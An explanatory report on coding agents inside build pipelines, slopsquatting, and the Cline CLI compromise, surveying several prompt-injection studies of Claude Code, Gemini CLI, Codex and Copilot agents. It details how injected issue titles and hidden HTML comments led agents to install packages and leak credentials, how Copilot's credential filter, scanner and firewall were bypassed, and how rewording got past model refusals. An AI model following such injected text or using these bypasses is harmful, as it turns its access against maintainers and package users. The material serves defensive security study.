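# AI Coding Agents as Privileged Insiders in Build Pipelines, and the Risk of Slopsquatting

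## Coding agents, build pipelines and package registries

A coding agent is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, inside a program that lets it read files, run commands and change code over many steps. Given a task such as fixing a bug, the agent edits the relevant files, runs the tests, reads any error messages and tries again until the tests pass or it stops without a fix. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot. Developers first ran such agents on their own computers. Some projects now also run them inside the automated systems that test and release code, where an agent may hold credentials that let it change or publish the code.

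In 2026, ReversingLabs quoted Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, describing coding agents as "highly privileged insiders". An outsider who gets an agent to read malicious text can turn the agent's access against its owner. A second risk, slopsquatting, begins when a model generates the name of a software package that doesn't exist and an attacker registers that name. The two risks combine when an agent installs such a package, because the package's code then runs with the agent's access. Acalvio and ReversingLabs both sell security products, so the comparison with insiders needs support from incidents and tests.

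### How many developers use coding agents

The highest figures come from JetBrains, which makes programming tools and sells its own coding agents. Its *AI Coding Agents* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, weighted to resemble the worldwide developer population. Between May and July 2026, 90% of them used a coding agent at work at least once a week, and 68% used one daily. The share using Claude Code had risen to about 39%, from 18% in January.

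*Agents on a leash* (2026), from the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, reports a lower figure. In its April 2026 poll of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 59% used AI agents at work, up from 31% in 2025, and 37% used them daily. Part of the gap is probably because the poll included students, researchers and executives, and asked about agents for any kind of work. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that respondents to the site's larger annual survey are not a random sample, since they choose to take part and hear of it mainly through Stack Overflow's own channels.

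There is much less evidence on agents inside release systems. In that annual survey of more than 30,000 people, the main uses of AI in development were writing code in familiar areas (67%) and debugging (61%). Only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). In the April poll, 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval, so most agent use seems to happen with a developer nearby. But the 20% figure excludes agents that sort bug reports or review code, which can also run unattended with access to credentials.

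### From a proposed change to a release

An imaginary open-source library does arithmetic with dates. Its code sits in a repository, a folder that keeps the full history of every change, on a hosting site such as GitHub. A volunteer notices that the library gets leap years wrong. She opens an issue, a public note describing the problem, which anyone with an account can do on most public repositories. Then she copies the repository, corrects the code and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge her correction into the main version. A maintainer, one of the few people allowed to change the main version, reads it and accepts or rejects it.

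Opening the pull request starts a workflow, an automated job that the project has set up, before the maintainer has looked at the change. The workflow is a text file in the repository with a list of commands. GitHub starts a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine, which fetches the code and executes the commands. These install the other packages that the library needs, run the tests and report the result. GitHub then deletes the machine. Merging the change can start another workflow, and some workflows run on a schedule, for example every night. Together these workflows make up the project's CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline.

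The last step is to release the new version of the date library to a package registry, a public store of reusable code such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI (the Python Package Index) for Python. The release workflow must show that it is allowed to publish under the library's name. In the simplest arrangement, it does this with a token, a long string that works like a password. GitHub stores the token in encrypted form as a secret and passes it to a runner when the workflow file refers to it. A thief who copies the token can publish a version of the library as easily as the maintainer can, and programs that depend on the library may get that version the next time someone updates them.

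GitHub normally withholds secrets from a workflow that starts with a pull request from a stranger's copy of the repository, because the stranger may have altered the code that the runner is about to execute. A workflow that starts when someone opens an issue has no such restriction. It runs the project's own code and can receive the project's secrets. An issue contains only text, which is fairly harmless as long as no program on the runner acts on it.

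To save time, workflows also cache the packages they download so that later workflows can reuse them. A job with few rights can therefore sometimes leave files in the cache that a job with more rights will load.

### Where an agent can sit on the path

On a developer's machine, an agent generally works with the developer's own permissions. In *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, Gumbley and Ryan point out that developers need elevated privileges, and that an assistant may run commands, edit files, install packages and call outside services. It may also be able to read passwords and keys saved on the disk. They argue that a compromised assistant can move from there to production systems. The safeguard is that the developer can refuse a command, but Gumbley and Ryan doubt how well this works, since people who see many requests begin to approve them without reading them.

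An agent can also triage incoming issues by labelling them, spotting duplicates and perhaps posting a first reply. This requires little more than permission to read issues and attach labels. But the runner on which the agent works may also hold a copy of the code, a temporary credential for the repository, the API key for the AI model, and the shared cache. If the agent can run arbitrary commands, it can reach all of these. In the case of Cline, itself a coding agent, the chain of events from an issue title to an unauthorised release began with a triage agent that had this kind of access.

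Code review agents read pull requests and comment on them, and some projects also let them push corrections. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes teams that report pressure on their reviews as AI produces more of the changes. Using an agent to review these changes is an obvious way to relieve reviewers, but everything the agent reads may come from a stranger.

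At the release stage, an agent might write the release notes, raise the version number or fix a build that failed overnight. The runner for this job is the one that receives the publishing token. A mistake here affects everyone who installs the package, as well as the project itself.

In each position, the agent can reach whatever the job's permissions allow, which is often more than the task requires. A maintainer who thinks of a triage agent as only adding labels may have given it access to a machine with much more on it than labeling needs.

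### Prompt injection

An agent differs from other automated scripts with the same access because strangers can influence what it does by writing to it. Prompt injection is text from an outsider that a model receives as data but follows as an instruction.

Suppose the date library's maintainer has told a triage agent to summarise each new issue in two sentences. Someone files a real report about leap years and adds a last line asking any AI that reads the report to answer in rhyme. The agent should treat this line as part of the material to summarise. If it posts a rhyming summary instead, the injection has worked, and the stranger needed only a public form to do it.

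An ordinary program does not have this weakness in the same way. A script that counts the words in an issue will count them whatever they are. A language model, however, receives its operator's instructions and the stranger's text as one sequence. Developers train models to give the operator priority, but nothing in the model strictly separates the two. The consequences depend on the model's tools. A chatbot that falls for the rhyme produces a silly paragraph, but an agent that can run commands may run one the stranger chose.

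Jeff Williams, chief technology officer of Contrast Security, told ReversingLabs that such text can hide in places including code, documentation, tickets, comments, logs, tool output and package descriptions. He described the problem as "constraining a deputy that already has access to the software factory".

### How a package name becomes running code

Little modern software is written from scratch. A program that needs to read a spreadsheet or contact a website uses a package that somebody else has published, and a package manager, such as pip for Python or the npm program for JavaScript, fetches it. The developer types an install command followed by a name. Several things then happen without further questions:

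1. The package manager asks the registry for the package with exactly that name. If there is none, the registry returns an error and the installation stops.
2. If the name exists, the package manager picks a version, usually the newest one that fits the project's stated limits.
3. It reads the list of dependencies, the other packages that this one needs, and repeats the lookup for each of them and for their dependencies in turn. One command can bring in hundreds of packages that the developer has never heard of.
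4. It downloads the packages, unpacks them and runs any install scripts.

An install script is code in a package that runs automatically when the package is installed. Developers use these scripts for ordinary tasks such as compiling a component for the user's machine. Attackers like them because the code runs with the permissions of whoever gave the install command, before anyone has used the package or opened its files. Some package managers now block install scripts unless the user allows them, and many PyPI packages come in a prebuilt form that runs no code during installation. Even when nothing runs during installation, the package's code still runs once a program loads it.

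A lockfile gives partial protection. It is a file in the repository that records the exact version of every installed package, normally with a cryptographic fingerprint of its contents. A runner that installs from the lockfile gets the same files as the developer did, and a tampered copy fails the fingerprint check. But when a developer or an agent adds a new package, the package manager records in the lockfile whatever the registry supplied under that name, even if it is malicious, and every runner then installs it.

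Package registries mostly give names to whoever asks first. Churilov (2026) notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can register packages on npm and PyPI, and that neither registry reviews a first upload. PyPI does keep a list of prohibited names, and npm lets an organisation own a prefix under which no outsider can publish. But even with about 4.2 million names on npm and 857,000 on PyPI, a stranger can register almost any plausible combination of words that nobody has taken.

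### Slopsquatting, typosquatting and dependency confusion

Language models sometimes write code that refers to packages that do not exist, which is called package hallucination. The leading models that Churilov tested in 2026 did this in roughly one of every 20 to 28 package references. Usually the registry returns an error when the developer tries to install the package, and the developer looks for the right one. Slopsquatting is the practice of registering a package name that models invent, so that anyone who follows the model's suggestion installs the registrant's code.

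In the attack Churilov describes, the attacker puts many programming questions to one or more models, collects the package names they invent and publishes a malicious package under each. When a developer later asks a similar question and the model produces one of those names, the install command, which would otherwise have failed, installs the malicious package. The attacker needs no contact with the developer or with the company behind the model. Uploads are free, and Churilov puts the cost of querying five models on the scale of his own study at about $1,160. The attack works only if a model invents the same name more than once.

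Two older attacks also exploit confusion over names. In typosquatting, the attacker registers a name one or two characters away from that of a popular package and waits for someone to mistype it. Dependency confusion, which requires no typing error, exploits the private names that many companies give their internal packages. In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan showed that if an outsider publishes a package with the same name on a public registry, a package manager may fetch it instead of the company's own.

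These attacks need different remedies. Copying a name from the official documentation prevents typing errors, and configuring the package manager to look only in the company's store prevents dependency confusion. Neither helps a developer who accurately copies a wrong name supplied by a model. Slopsquatting differs from typosquatting in that the model makes the error, but a name's appearance is a poor guide to which attack is under way. Of the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented, 54 were one character away from a real package.

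The word "slopsquatting" joins "AI slop", a dismissive term for low-quality AI output, to "typosquatting". Seth Larson, developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, coined it in April 2025, and a post by Andrew Nesbitt, the creator of the package-tracking service Ecosyste.ms, made it popular (Gooding, 2025). In a definition that Willison (2025) reproduced, Nesbitt credited Larson with the name and called the practice "the AI brother of typosquatting". Some web pages instead credit Bar Lanyado, a security researcher who had drawn attention to invented package names in 2023.

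A coding agent can invent a package name and run that package's install script with nobody watching, whereas a chatbot's user still has to type the install command and has a moment to question the name. TechTarget describes attackers as waiting for "a developer or an AI agent" to install their package. Agents may invent fewer names, however, because they can look a name up before using it. Churilov did not test agents with that ability, so his rates may not apply to them.

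However, a lookup only establishes that the package exists. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of respondents trusted AI output when they could easily verify it. A package name seems about as easy to verify as anything a model produces, because the installation either works or fails, but it also works once an attacker has registered the name. The install script can then read the developer's files if the agent is on a developer's laptop, or may be able to read the publishing token if the agent is on a release runner.

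## The Cline compromise, from an issue title to an unauthorised release

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers use as a code editor extension or as a command-line program, the Cline CLI, which they install from npm. On 17 February 2026, someone outside the company published a version of the CLI that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent. The compromise probably began with the agent that Cline had set up eight weeks earlier to triage issues on its GitHub repository.

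Cline has published an account of the case, as have the researcher who found the flaw and several security companies. The accounts agree on how an attack could work and what the release contained. It is less certain how the person behind the release obtained a publishing token.

### An agent that anyone could start

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that ran whenever someone opened an issue. It used Claude Code, through a ready-made Anthropic component for GitHub workflows, to analyse the issue and respond. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, writes in *Clinejection* (2026) that the workflow was meant to save the maintainers some work.

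By default, Anthropic's component responds only to people with write access to the repository. Cline changed this setting so that any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue. *Security* (2025), Anthropic's documentation for the component, calls this option "a significant security risk" and reserves it for workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as labelling issues. Cline used the agent for a similar purpose but gave it much wider permissions, allowing it to read and write files, fetch web pages and run shell commands. The workflow also copied each issue's title directly into the agent's prompt, among the maintainers' instructions.

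Khan tested the weakness on a copy of the repository, using his own API key. He wrote an issue title containing an instruction to install a package he controlled. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, installed it in every attempt, though Khan does not say how many he made. The package manager then ran the package's install script on the triage runner before the agent could look at the code.

### Why the triage workflow's lack of publishing secrets did not help

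The triage runner held little worth stealing. The workflow's GitHub credential could read the code and write to issues, but could not change the code. The only other secret the workflow received directly was the API key for Claude. Cline kept its publishing tokens for other workflows, including one that published a test version of Cline every night at about 2 a.m. UTC. That workflow ran on a separate machine, so a program on the triage runner could not read its files directly.

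But the triage workflow and the nightly workflow shared a cache. The nightly workflow stored a copy of its downloaded packages there under a key, a label calculated from the project's lockfile. On later nights, if the lockfile had not changed, the workflow calculated the same key, found the stored copy and unpacked it.

The key identifies the lockfile, not the stored files, so if someone else has saved different files under the same key, the workflow unpacks those instead. This is called cache poisoning, and it can let code in those files run with the workflow's access. GitHub warns in its documentation that workflows restore cached files exactly as they are, and advises developers to treat them as untrusted.

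The triage workflow only answered issues, but it could write to this cache because GitHub separates caches mainly by branch, and both workflows ran on the repository's default branch. Its file did not have to mention caching. GitHub knew of the general danger. Its code-scanning documentation describes, without mentioning AI, how an attacker can use the cache to move from a workflow with few rights to one with many.

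Nobody can overwrite a cache entry, and the triage workflow had no permission to delete one. However, GitHub (2025) allows each repository 10 GB of cache by default and removes the least recently used entries when the total exceeds that limit. An intruder could therefore fill the cache with junk until GitHub removed the genuine entries, then save poisoned files under the freed keys.

The accounts differ slightly on how quickly GitHub removed surplus cache entries. Khan and Cline both write that it did so immediately, but according to GitHub's *New date for enforcement of cache eviction policy* (2025), the company was moving from a check every 24 hours to one every hour. Immediate or hourly removal would leave time to poison the cache between nightly releases. Khan notes that the attack would have been much harder under the old daily check.

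Cline's production release workflow did not use the cache, and Cline later told Khan that a maintainer had to approve each production release. Neither precaution covered the nightly tokens, which could also publish production releases. The VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX, which distribute Cline's editor extension, tie a token to a publisher rather than to a single extension, and Cline published its nightly and production extensions under the same publisher identity. On npm, a token can be limited to one package, but the nightly and production versions of the CLI were the same package. Anyone who copied a nightly token could therefore publish a production release from their own computer, bypassing the workflow that required approval.

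### Thirty-nine days, then the wrong token

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting form and by email to Cline's security address. On 8 January he emailed a Cline developer, and on 18 January he sent a direct message to the chief executive. Nobody replied. He sent a last email on 7 February and received only a ticket number. On 9 February, 39 days after his first report, Khan published his findings.

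Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes. The same day, it removed caching from the workflows that handled publishing tokens and began rotating the tokens (issuing new ones and revoking the old). According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the rotation worked for the two extension stores but failed for npm, where Cline deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Cline then checked npm's page of organisation tokens, which showed no active tokens, but the page did not list tokens of the exposed kind.

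On 10 February an anonymous correspondent warned Khan by email that they had tokens for npm and Open VSX that still worked. Khan passed the message on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every earlier token. Cline also said that it had audited all releases between 21 December and 9 February, including 41 versions on npm, and had found no unauthorised ones, and that users did not need to do anything.

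The audit was a sensible check on what had already happened, but it could not show whether a stolen token still worked. Cline would have had to try the old token to find out. Some later accounts, including Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), describe a second rotation on 11 February. If there was one, it also missed the exposed token, which somebody used six days later. Cline then wrote to Khan that he had been right about the rotation and that the company should have investigated more carefully.

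### The release of 17 February

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, somebody used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the Cline CLI. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) shows that it differed from the previous version, 2.2.3, only in the package's manifest, the file that gives its name, version and scripts. The manifest had a new version number and a new install script that downloaded OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can execute commands and read files there.

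Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated 2.3.0 at 11:30, about eight hours after 2.3.0 had appeared. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that a monitoring system run by the security company StepSecurity had flagged 2.3.0 within 14 minutes of its release. The system flagged it partly because it came from an ordinary user account and had no signed record of its origin. Earlier releases had such a record because they came from a GitHub workflow through trusted publishing, a method in which npm accepts a short-lived credential from one particular workflow and attaches the record to the package.

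Cline already had a safer way to publish, through npm's trusted publishing. Its mistake, as far as Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, could tell from npm's records, was to leave the older, token-based method enabled as well. npm's documentation strongly recommends restricting token-based publishing once trusted publishing works. While npm still accepted the long-lived token, anyone who stole it could use it to publish a release.

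Security companies disagreed about how much harm OpenClaw could do. Likhith considers it particularly dangerous to install in secret, because it can run as a permanent background service with access to passwords and keys, and because older versions had a critical flaw that let an attacker take control of it. Plate, of Endor Labs, rates the impact as low and says the release had "more the character of a prank". His reading fits the details better, since the install script did not start the background service and fetched the newest version of OpenClaw, which already had a fix for the flaw Likhith cites. But the publisher chose what to install, and the same line in the manifest could have fetched a program that steals passwords.

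The editor extension would have been a much bigger target than the CLI. Khan puts its installs at about five million, and many copies update automatically. Cline compared every version in the two extension stores with its own records up to 17 February and found no unauthorised release.

### What 4,000 downloads means

StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads of version 2.3.0. The security company grith used this number in the title of *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), but npm counts downloads, not machines. Automated scanners, registry mirrors and build systems all add to the total, and one machine can download a package several times. Some downloads will also have gone to temporary runners that disappeared minutes later, or to computers set to block install scripts.

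Plate found 418,545 downloads of the CLI in the 30 days up to 17 February, or about 4,650 in an average eight-hour period. The four thousand downloads are therefore about what the package would have had in the same time on any other day, including whatever automated traffic it usually attracts. Microsoft's security staff, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. This confirms that the script worked on some real machines, though nobody has published a count.

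### Who got in, and how

Khan first suspected an attack when he looked at Cline's public workflow records. Several nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February had failed at a clean-up step that hardly ever fails. Khan's own open-source cache-poisoning tool causes the same failure when it malfunctions. He concluded that somebody had probably poisoned Cline's cache, perhaps with his tool. He called the triage workflow "the most obvious path" but wrote that it was unclear whether the intruder had used it.

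A later investigation made that path seem more likely. Michael Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, searched a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue from Cline's repository. Someone had opened it on 28 January with a prompt injection in the title, then closed it and changed the title about five minutes later. The injection closely resembled the ones in Khan's test copy of the repository. Khan confirmed to Bargury that this copy had been public until recently.

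Contrary to the usual account, Khan's article did not prompt the injection attempt, which came 12 days before it. Khan's test issues may have prompted it, since anyone could have read them in the test copy from 2 January. Cline had received a report of the flaw almost four weeks before the attempt. Khan denies any part in the attack. In an update reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026), he states that he did not carry out overt tests on Cline's own repository.

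The archive shows that somebody opened the issue, but not what the agent did in response. The issue's author had deleted the files that the injection relied on, and Bargury could not recover them. He still expresses high confidence that this person stole Cline's credentials and published version 2.3.0. However, a table in the *Claude Code transcript* (2026) of his AI-assisted investigation rates confidence that the issue's author published the release as "low", and notes that no direct evidence connects the two.

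The lower rating seems right for that last step. Nearly three weeks passed between the issue and the release, and in that time someone could have passed a token on, or a second intruder could have copied the method. The anonymous email of 10 February shows that someone claimed to have working tokens, but not who they were or how they got them. SafeDep also notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the theft was done. Still, an injection attempt on 28 January, strange failures in the nightly workflow from 31 January and a stolen npm token on 17 February are what one would expect if Khan's chain had worked from start to finish, and no other explanation has comparable evidence.

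### Cline's accounts and Khan's

Cline described the incident twice, and the descriptions differ considerably. Its security advisory, which the public vulnerability database OSV reproduces as *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), covers only the release. It gives the times, the added script, instructions for removing OpenClaw and a severity rating of "low". It mentions that an unauthorised party used a compromised token, but omits the triage agent, the shared cache and the failed rotation.

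Bargury objected to the rating and thought the severity "as high as it gets". The rating concerns the release, which did little damage, whereas Bargury's judgement concerns the flaw behind it, which could have given an outsider control over all of Cline's main distribution channels. Cline maintains that it delivered no malicious code to anyone, because OpenClaw is legitimate software, but a separate database entry, OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), is titled "Malicious code in cline (npm)". A script that secretly installs an agent with access to the user's files is reasonable grounds for a warning, whatever the agent's reputation.

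The post-mortem is much franker than the advisory. It confirms every step of Khan's explanation of the flaw, from the open trigger to the shared cache, and also explains why Cline's check of the npm token failed. Cline writes that giving a language model shell access while it processes text from strangers is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

The post-mortem leaves out some of what Khan recorded. It acknowledges that Cline did not act on the report of 1 January until Khan went public, but does not mention that he had tried to contact Cline on three further dates. It also omits the warning of 10 February and Cline's assurance the next day that no old token still worked. Those two messages show that Cline had a specific reason to test the npm token a week before somebody used it.

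Cline does not state definitively in its post-mortem how the thief got the token. It explains what an attacker "could" do and thanks Khan for finding signs of compromise in the nightly workflows. It does not state that its own investigation found a poisoned cache entry, or that the triage agent followed the injection of 28 January.

Cline writes that it successfully rotated the Open VSX token on 9 February, but the anonymous correspondent claimed a day later to have a working one. The correspondent may have been bluffing or may not have tried the token since the rotation.

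### What Cline and GitHub repaired

Cline removed its AI triage workflows. It has committed to giving any future automation of this kind read-only permissions and no shell access. Workflows that handle publishing credentials no longer use the cache. After rotating a credential, staff must now test that the old one no longer works instead of relying on a dashboard. Cline was also setting up a formal process, with deadlines, for handling vulnerability reports, and bringing in outside firms to audit its pipeline.

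Cline now publishes to npm only through trusted publishing and keeps no long-lived token. According to grith, this change alone would have prevented the attack. It would have left the thief with no token to keep until 17 February. But an intruder whose code is running inside the release workflow might still be able to publish from there, with the short-lived credential npm grants it. Keeping untrusted cached files out of the workflow is therefore at least as important.

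Khan had also recommended publishing nightly versions under a separate name, with credentials that work for nothing else. The post-mortem does not list this among the fixes, though Cline was still reviewing its other automation credentials when the post-mortem came out.

In June 2026, GitHub stopped workflows that outsiders can start from writing to the default branch's cache, though they can still read it (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). A triage workflow like Cline's, which ran whenever a stranger opened an issue, could not poison the cache today. But the rule depends on what starts a workflow, not on what it reads, so scheduled workflows keep full access. A triage agent that runs nightly over all new issues reads the same text from strangers and can still write to the shared cache.

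### The links in the chain

Most steps in the attack did not require AI. The list follows the route Khan described, which is likely but not proven, and ends with the failures that allowed a flaw to lead to the unauthorised release.

1. Any GitHub user could start the triage workflow. This is an ordinary feature of pipelines, and it's usually harmless when the workflow only runs fixed commands.
2. The agent treated an issue title as an instruction. This link needed a language model. Older workflows can have a similar fault if they paste a stranger's text into a shell command, and Bargury found that the author of the January issue had tried exactly that on another company's test repository a day earlier.
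3. The agent could run shell commands. This also depended on the agent, or more precisely on the tools that Cline had given it. With permission only to read files and label issues, it could have written a foolish reply but could not have installed a package.
4. The triage workflow could write to a cache that the nightly release workflow used. This was an ordinary pipeline fault, and GitHub has since closed it for workflows that outsiders can start.
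5. The nightly workflow loaded cached files while it had access to publishing tokens. This was an ordinary fault, which Cline repaired on 9 February.
6. The nightly tokens could publish production releases. This was an ordinary fault, partly due to the way the extension stores issue tokens.
7. Cline did not act on a private report for 39 days. This was a failure of organisation.
8. Cline deleted the wrong npm token and checked the result on a page that did not show the right one. This was an ordinary mistake, and without it a token stolen before 9 February would have been worthless on 17 February.
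9. npm still accepted a long-lived token for a package that already used trusted publishing. This was an ordinary fault in the package's settings.
10. npm ran the new install script on users' machines without asking them. This is how npm normally behaved at the time, and it works the same way whether the script installs an AI agent or anything else.

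## Other coding agents in GitHub workflows and how many are exposed

Other coding agents have had weaknesses like the one in Cline's triage agent. Between December 2025 and August 2026, four groups of researchers published tests of agents from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and GitHub. Each group got at least one agent to leak credentials or private files by writing text on GitHub for it to read. Three of the groups work for companies that sell security products or services (Aikido, Noma and Novee), so they have a commercial reason to stress the danger. But Anthropic, Google and GitHub fixed or paid for several of the findings, which they probably would not have done if the attacks did not work. The evidence on how many projects are exposed is much weaker.

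### A triage agent with only four commands

Aikido Security published its tests in December 2025 and called the flaw PromptPwnd. Daelman's report, *PromptPwnd*, focuses on Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent. Google used the agent to triage issues in Gemini CLI's own repository, and the workflow copied each new issue's title and body into the prompt. Daelman tested this on a private copy of the repository with test credentials.

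Google had limited its agent much more tightly than Cline had. The agent could run only four commands, which printed text or let it view, edit and comment on issues. But it had access to the API key for Gemini, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token with write access to issues and pull requests. Daelman put instructions in a test issue, and the model followed them by copying the API key and the GitHub token into the issue's text. On a public repository, anyone could have read them. According to Daelman, the cloud token could have leaked in the same way.

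Khan's route through Cline's pipeline required an agent that could install a package, but here the agent only needed permission to edit an issue. Google had also passed strangers' text through environment variables (named values that a workflow hands to a program). This standard precaution keeps the shell from running the text as a command, but the model still reads it.

Daelman found similar risks in three other products, though mostly where a project had changed the default settings:

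- Daelman called the setting that opens Anthropic's Claude Code component to every GitHub user "extremely dangerous", and could almost always get a privileged GitHub token out of a workflow that used it. This was true even when the workflow did not paste a stranger's text into the prompt, because Claude could fetch the text with its own tools. Cline switched on this setting later the same month.
- OpenAI's component for Codex also ignores outsiders by default. A project had to change that and a second safety setting before the workflow became vulnerable.
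- GitHub's AI Inference, a component that calls a language model from a workflow, became risky if the project let the model use GitHub's tools with a privileged token.

Aikido calls its work the first confirmed real-world demonstration that prompt injection can compromise a pipeline. On the same page, Daelman more cautiously writes of "one of the first verified instances", and CyberScoop attributes the claim of being first to him. The cautious wording is better because the test used a private copy of the workflow, though Google was using the original.

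### Agents that review code or write it

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published attacks on three agents under the name "Comment and Control". The name is a pun on "command and control", the usual term for the channel an attacker uses to direct malicious software. In Guan's tests that channel was GitHub. The instructions arrived in an issue or pull request, and the stolen credentials came back the same way. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* credits Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University with helping him.

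The first agent was Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic component that looks for security flaws in pull requests. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a copy of Guan's post, explains that the component inserted the pull request's title directly into the prompt and started Claude with no tool restrictions and all of the runner's environment variables. Guan wrote a title that led Claude to run commands and report their output as a security finding. The component then posted the output, including an Anthropic API key and a GitHub token, as a comment on the pull request. It also appeared in the workflow's log, where an attacker could collect it with less chance of anyone noticing.

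This attack works only on projects that have overridden GitHub's rule of withholding secrets from strangers' pull requests. Guan acknowledges this limit and says such projects exist, but does not say how many.

The second agent was Google's Gemini CLI component for issues. An issue title and a series of comments led it to post its own API key publicly.

The third agent, GitHub's Copilot coding agent, was the hardest target. A user assigns it an issue, and it writes the code and opens a pull request. GitHub had given it three protections that did not depend on the model's judgement: a filter that removed credentials from the shell in which the agent ran commands, a scanner that looked for credentials in the agent's changes before they left the runner, and a firewall that blocked most websites. Guan got past all three. The filter did not remove credentials from other programs on the same machine,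 and the shell could inspect those programs. The scanner recognised tokens by their usual form and missed an encoded copy. The firewall had to allow traffic to GitHub, where the agent delivers its work, so the credentials could be sent out in an ordinary pull request.

An outsider could not start the Copilot agent directly. Somebody at the project had to assign it the issue, but that person would not have seen the instructions because Guan had put them in an HTML comment. GitHub hides HTML comments when it displays the page, but they remain in the text the agent receives. A human check before the agent starts is therefore less useful than it sounds, unless the person reads the raw text.

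### Default configurations

Novee Security's tests went further because they did not depend on a customer's mistake. In *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, Witts (2026) reports that Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee, took pipeline secrets from the vendors' own repositories with the agents in their default configurations. Meged presented the details at Black Hat USA, a security conference, in August 2026.

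eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reports that an injection in a GitHub issue let an outsider run code on Claude Code's runner, read any file there and steal GitHub and Anthropic credentials. SC Media describes a later flaw that let the agent send out data by encoding it in requests to a repository on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and that the agent's network rules allowed. As with Copilot's firewall, a list of approved websites gave little protection when an outsider could control a page on one of them.

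Gemini CLI ran an outsider's code before starting its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain such code. The flaw received a severity score of 10, the maximum on the standard scale. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* explains that Codex worked in more than one pass and that an outsider's instructions could survive from one to the next. This resembles the shared cache in Cline's pipeline.

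Novee's result seems to conflict with Daelman's finding that Claude Code and Codex ignore outsiders by default, but the two probably mean different things by "default". Daelman describes a component's setting when a project first adds it. Meged attacked workflows the vendors themselves were running, which evidently accepted issues from strangers. eSecurity Planet adds that the vendors shipped similar configurations to customers, who could therefore have the same weakness without changing anything.

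### GitLost and the limits of read-only access

In the attacks described so far, the outsider wanted to obtain a credential or run code. An agent can also do harm with only permission to read files and reply to people.

GitHub Agentic Workflows, launched in 2026, let a team describe an automated job in ordinary language. GitHub's software turns the description into a workflow, and an agent based on Claude or GitHub Copilot carries it out. Levi's *GitLost* describes how Noma Labs, the research group of the security company Noma, got one of these agents to publish a file from a private repository. The public evidence comes from repositories that Noma set up for the test.

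The workflow started whenever someone assigned an issue to a person. It told the agent to read the issue's title and body and to post a comment in reply. The agent could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. The attack then took four steps:

1. The researchers opened an issue in the public repository. It looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer.
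2. An automation that was already in place assigned the issue, which started the workflow.
3. The agent followed the instructions in the issue and fetched the README, the introductory file, from both the public repository and a private one.
4. The agent posted the contents of both files as a comment on the public issue.

An attacker would have needed only the ability to open an issue, not programming skill or any rights in the organisation. Something had to start the workflow, but Levi found that events other than an assignment worked equally well.

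GitHub had built in safeguards against this kind of leak, but Levi kept rewording the request until a small change got the model to rephrase its answer instead of refusing. At least part of the protection therefore depended on the model refusing bad requests, and an attacker who can open one issue can usually open more to try other wordings.

The attack did not require permission to change code. Removing that permission protects a project from tampering, but it does not prevent leaks of private files. To leak them, an agent must read text from a stranger, have access to something confidential and be able to send it where the stranger can see it. The GitLost workflow had all three as part of its normal work. Posting a comment is technically a form of writing, but few maintainers would consider replying to an issue a dangerous permission, and an agent needs that permission to answer issues.

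The case also shows a gap in Cline's remedy of read-only permissions and no shell. Those limits would have stopped the attack Khan described, but they would not stop GitLost if the agent could read private repositories and reply in public. An agent that can read only the public repository it works in has no private files to leak, though it may still hold credentials.

The leaked README did no harm in itself, but in a real organisation the same permission could cover unreleased source code, internal documents and any passwords left in files. Deleting the comment would not help much, because anyone could already have copied it.

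Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) instead attributes the leak to the way the workflow was set up. There is a good argument for that view, since the credential GitHub normally gives a workflow covers only the repository it runs in, so somebody must have given this agent wider access. But there are ordinary reasons to do so. A company may keep its public documentation in one repository and the code it describes in another, and an agent that answers questions about the product would be more helpful if it could read both. GitHub's product allowed this setup, and its safeguards against misuse failed. It is unclear how many organisations have workflows set up this way.

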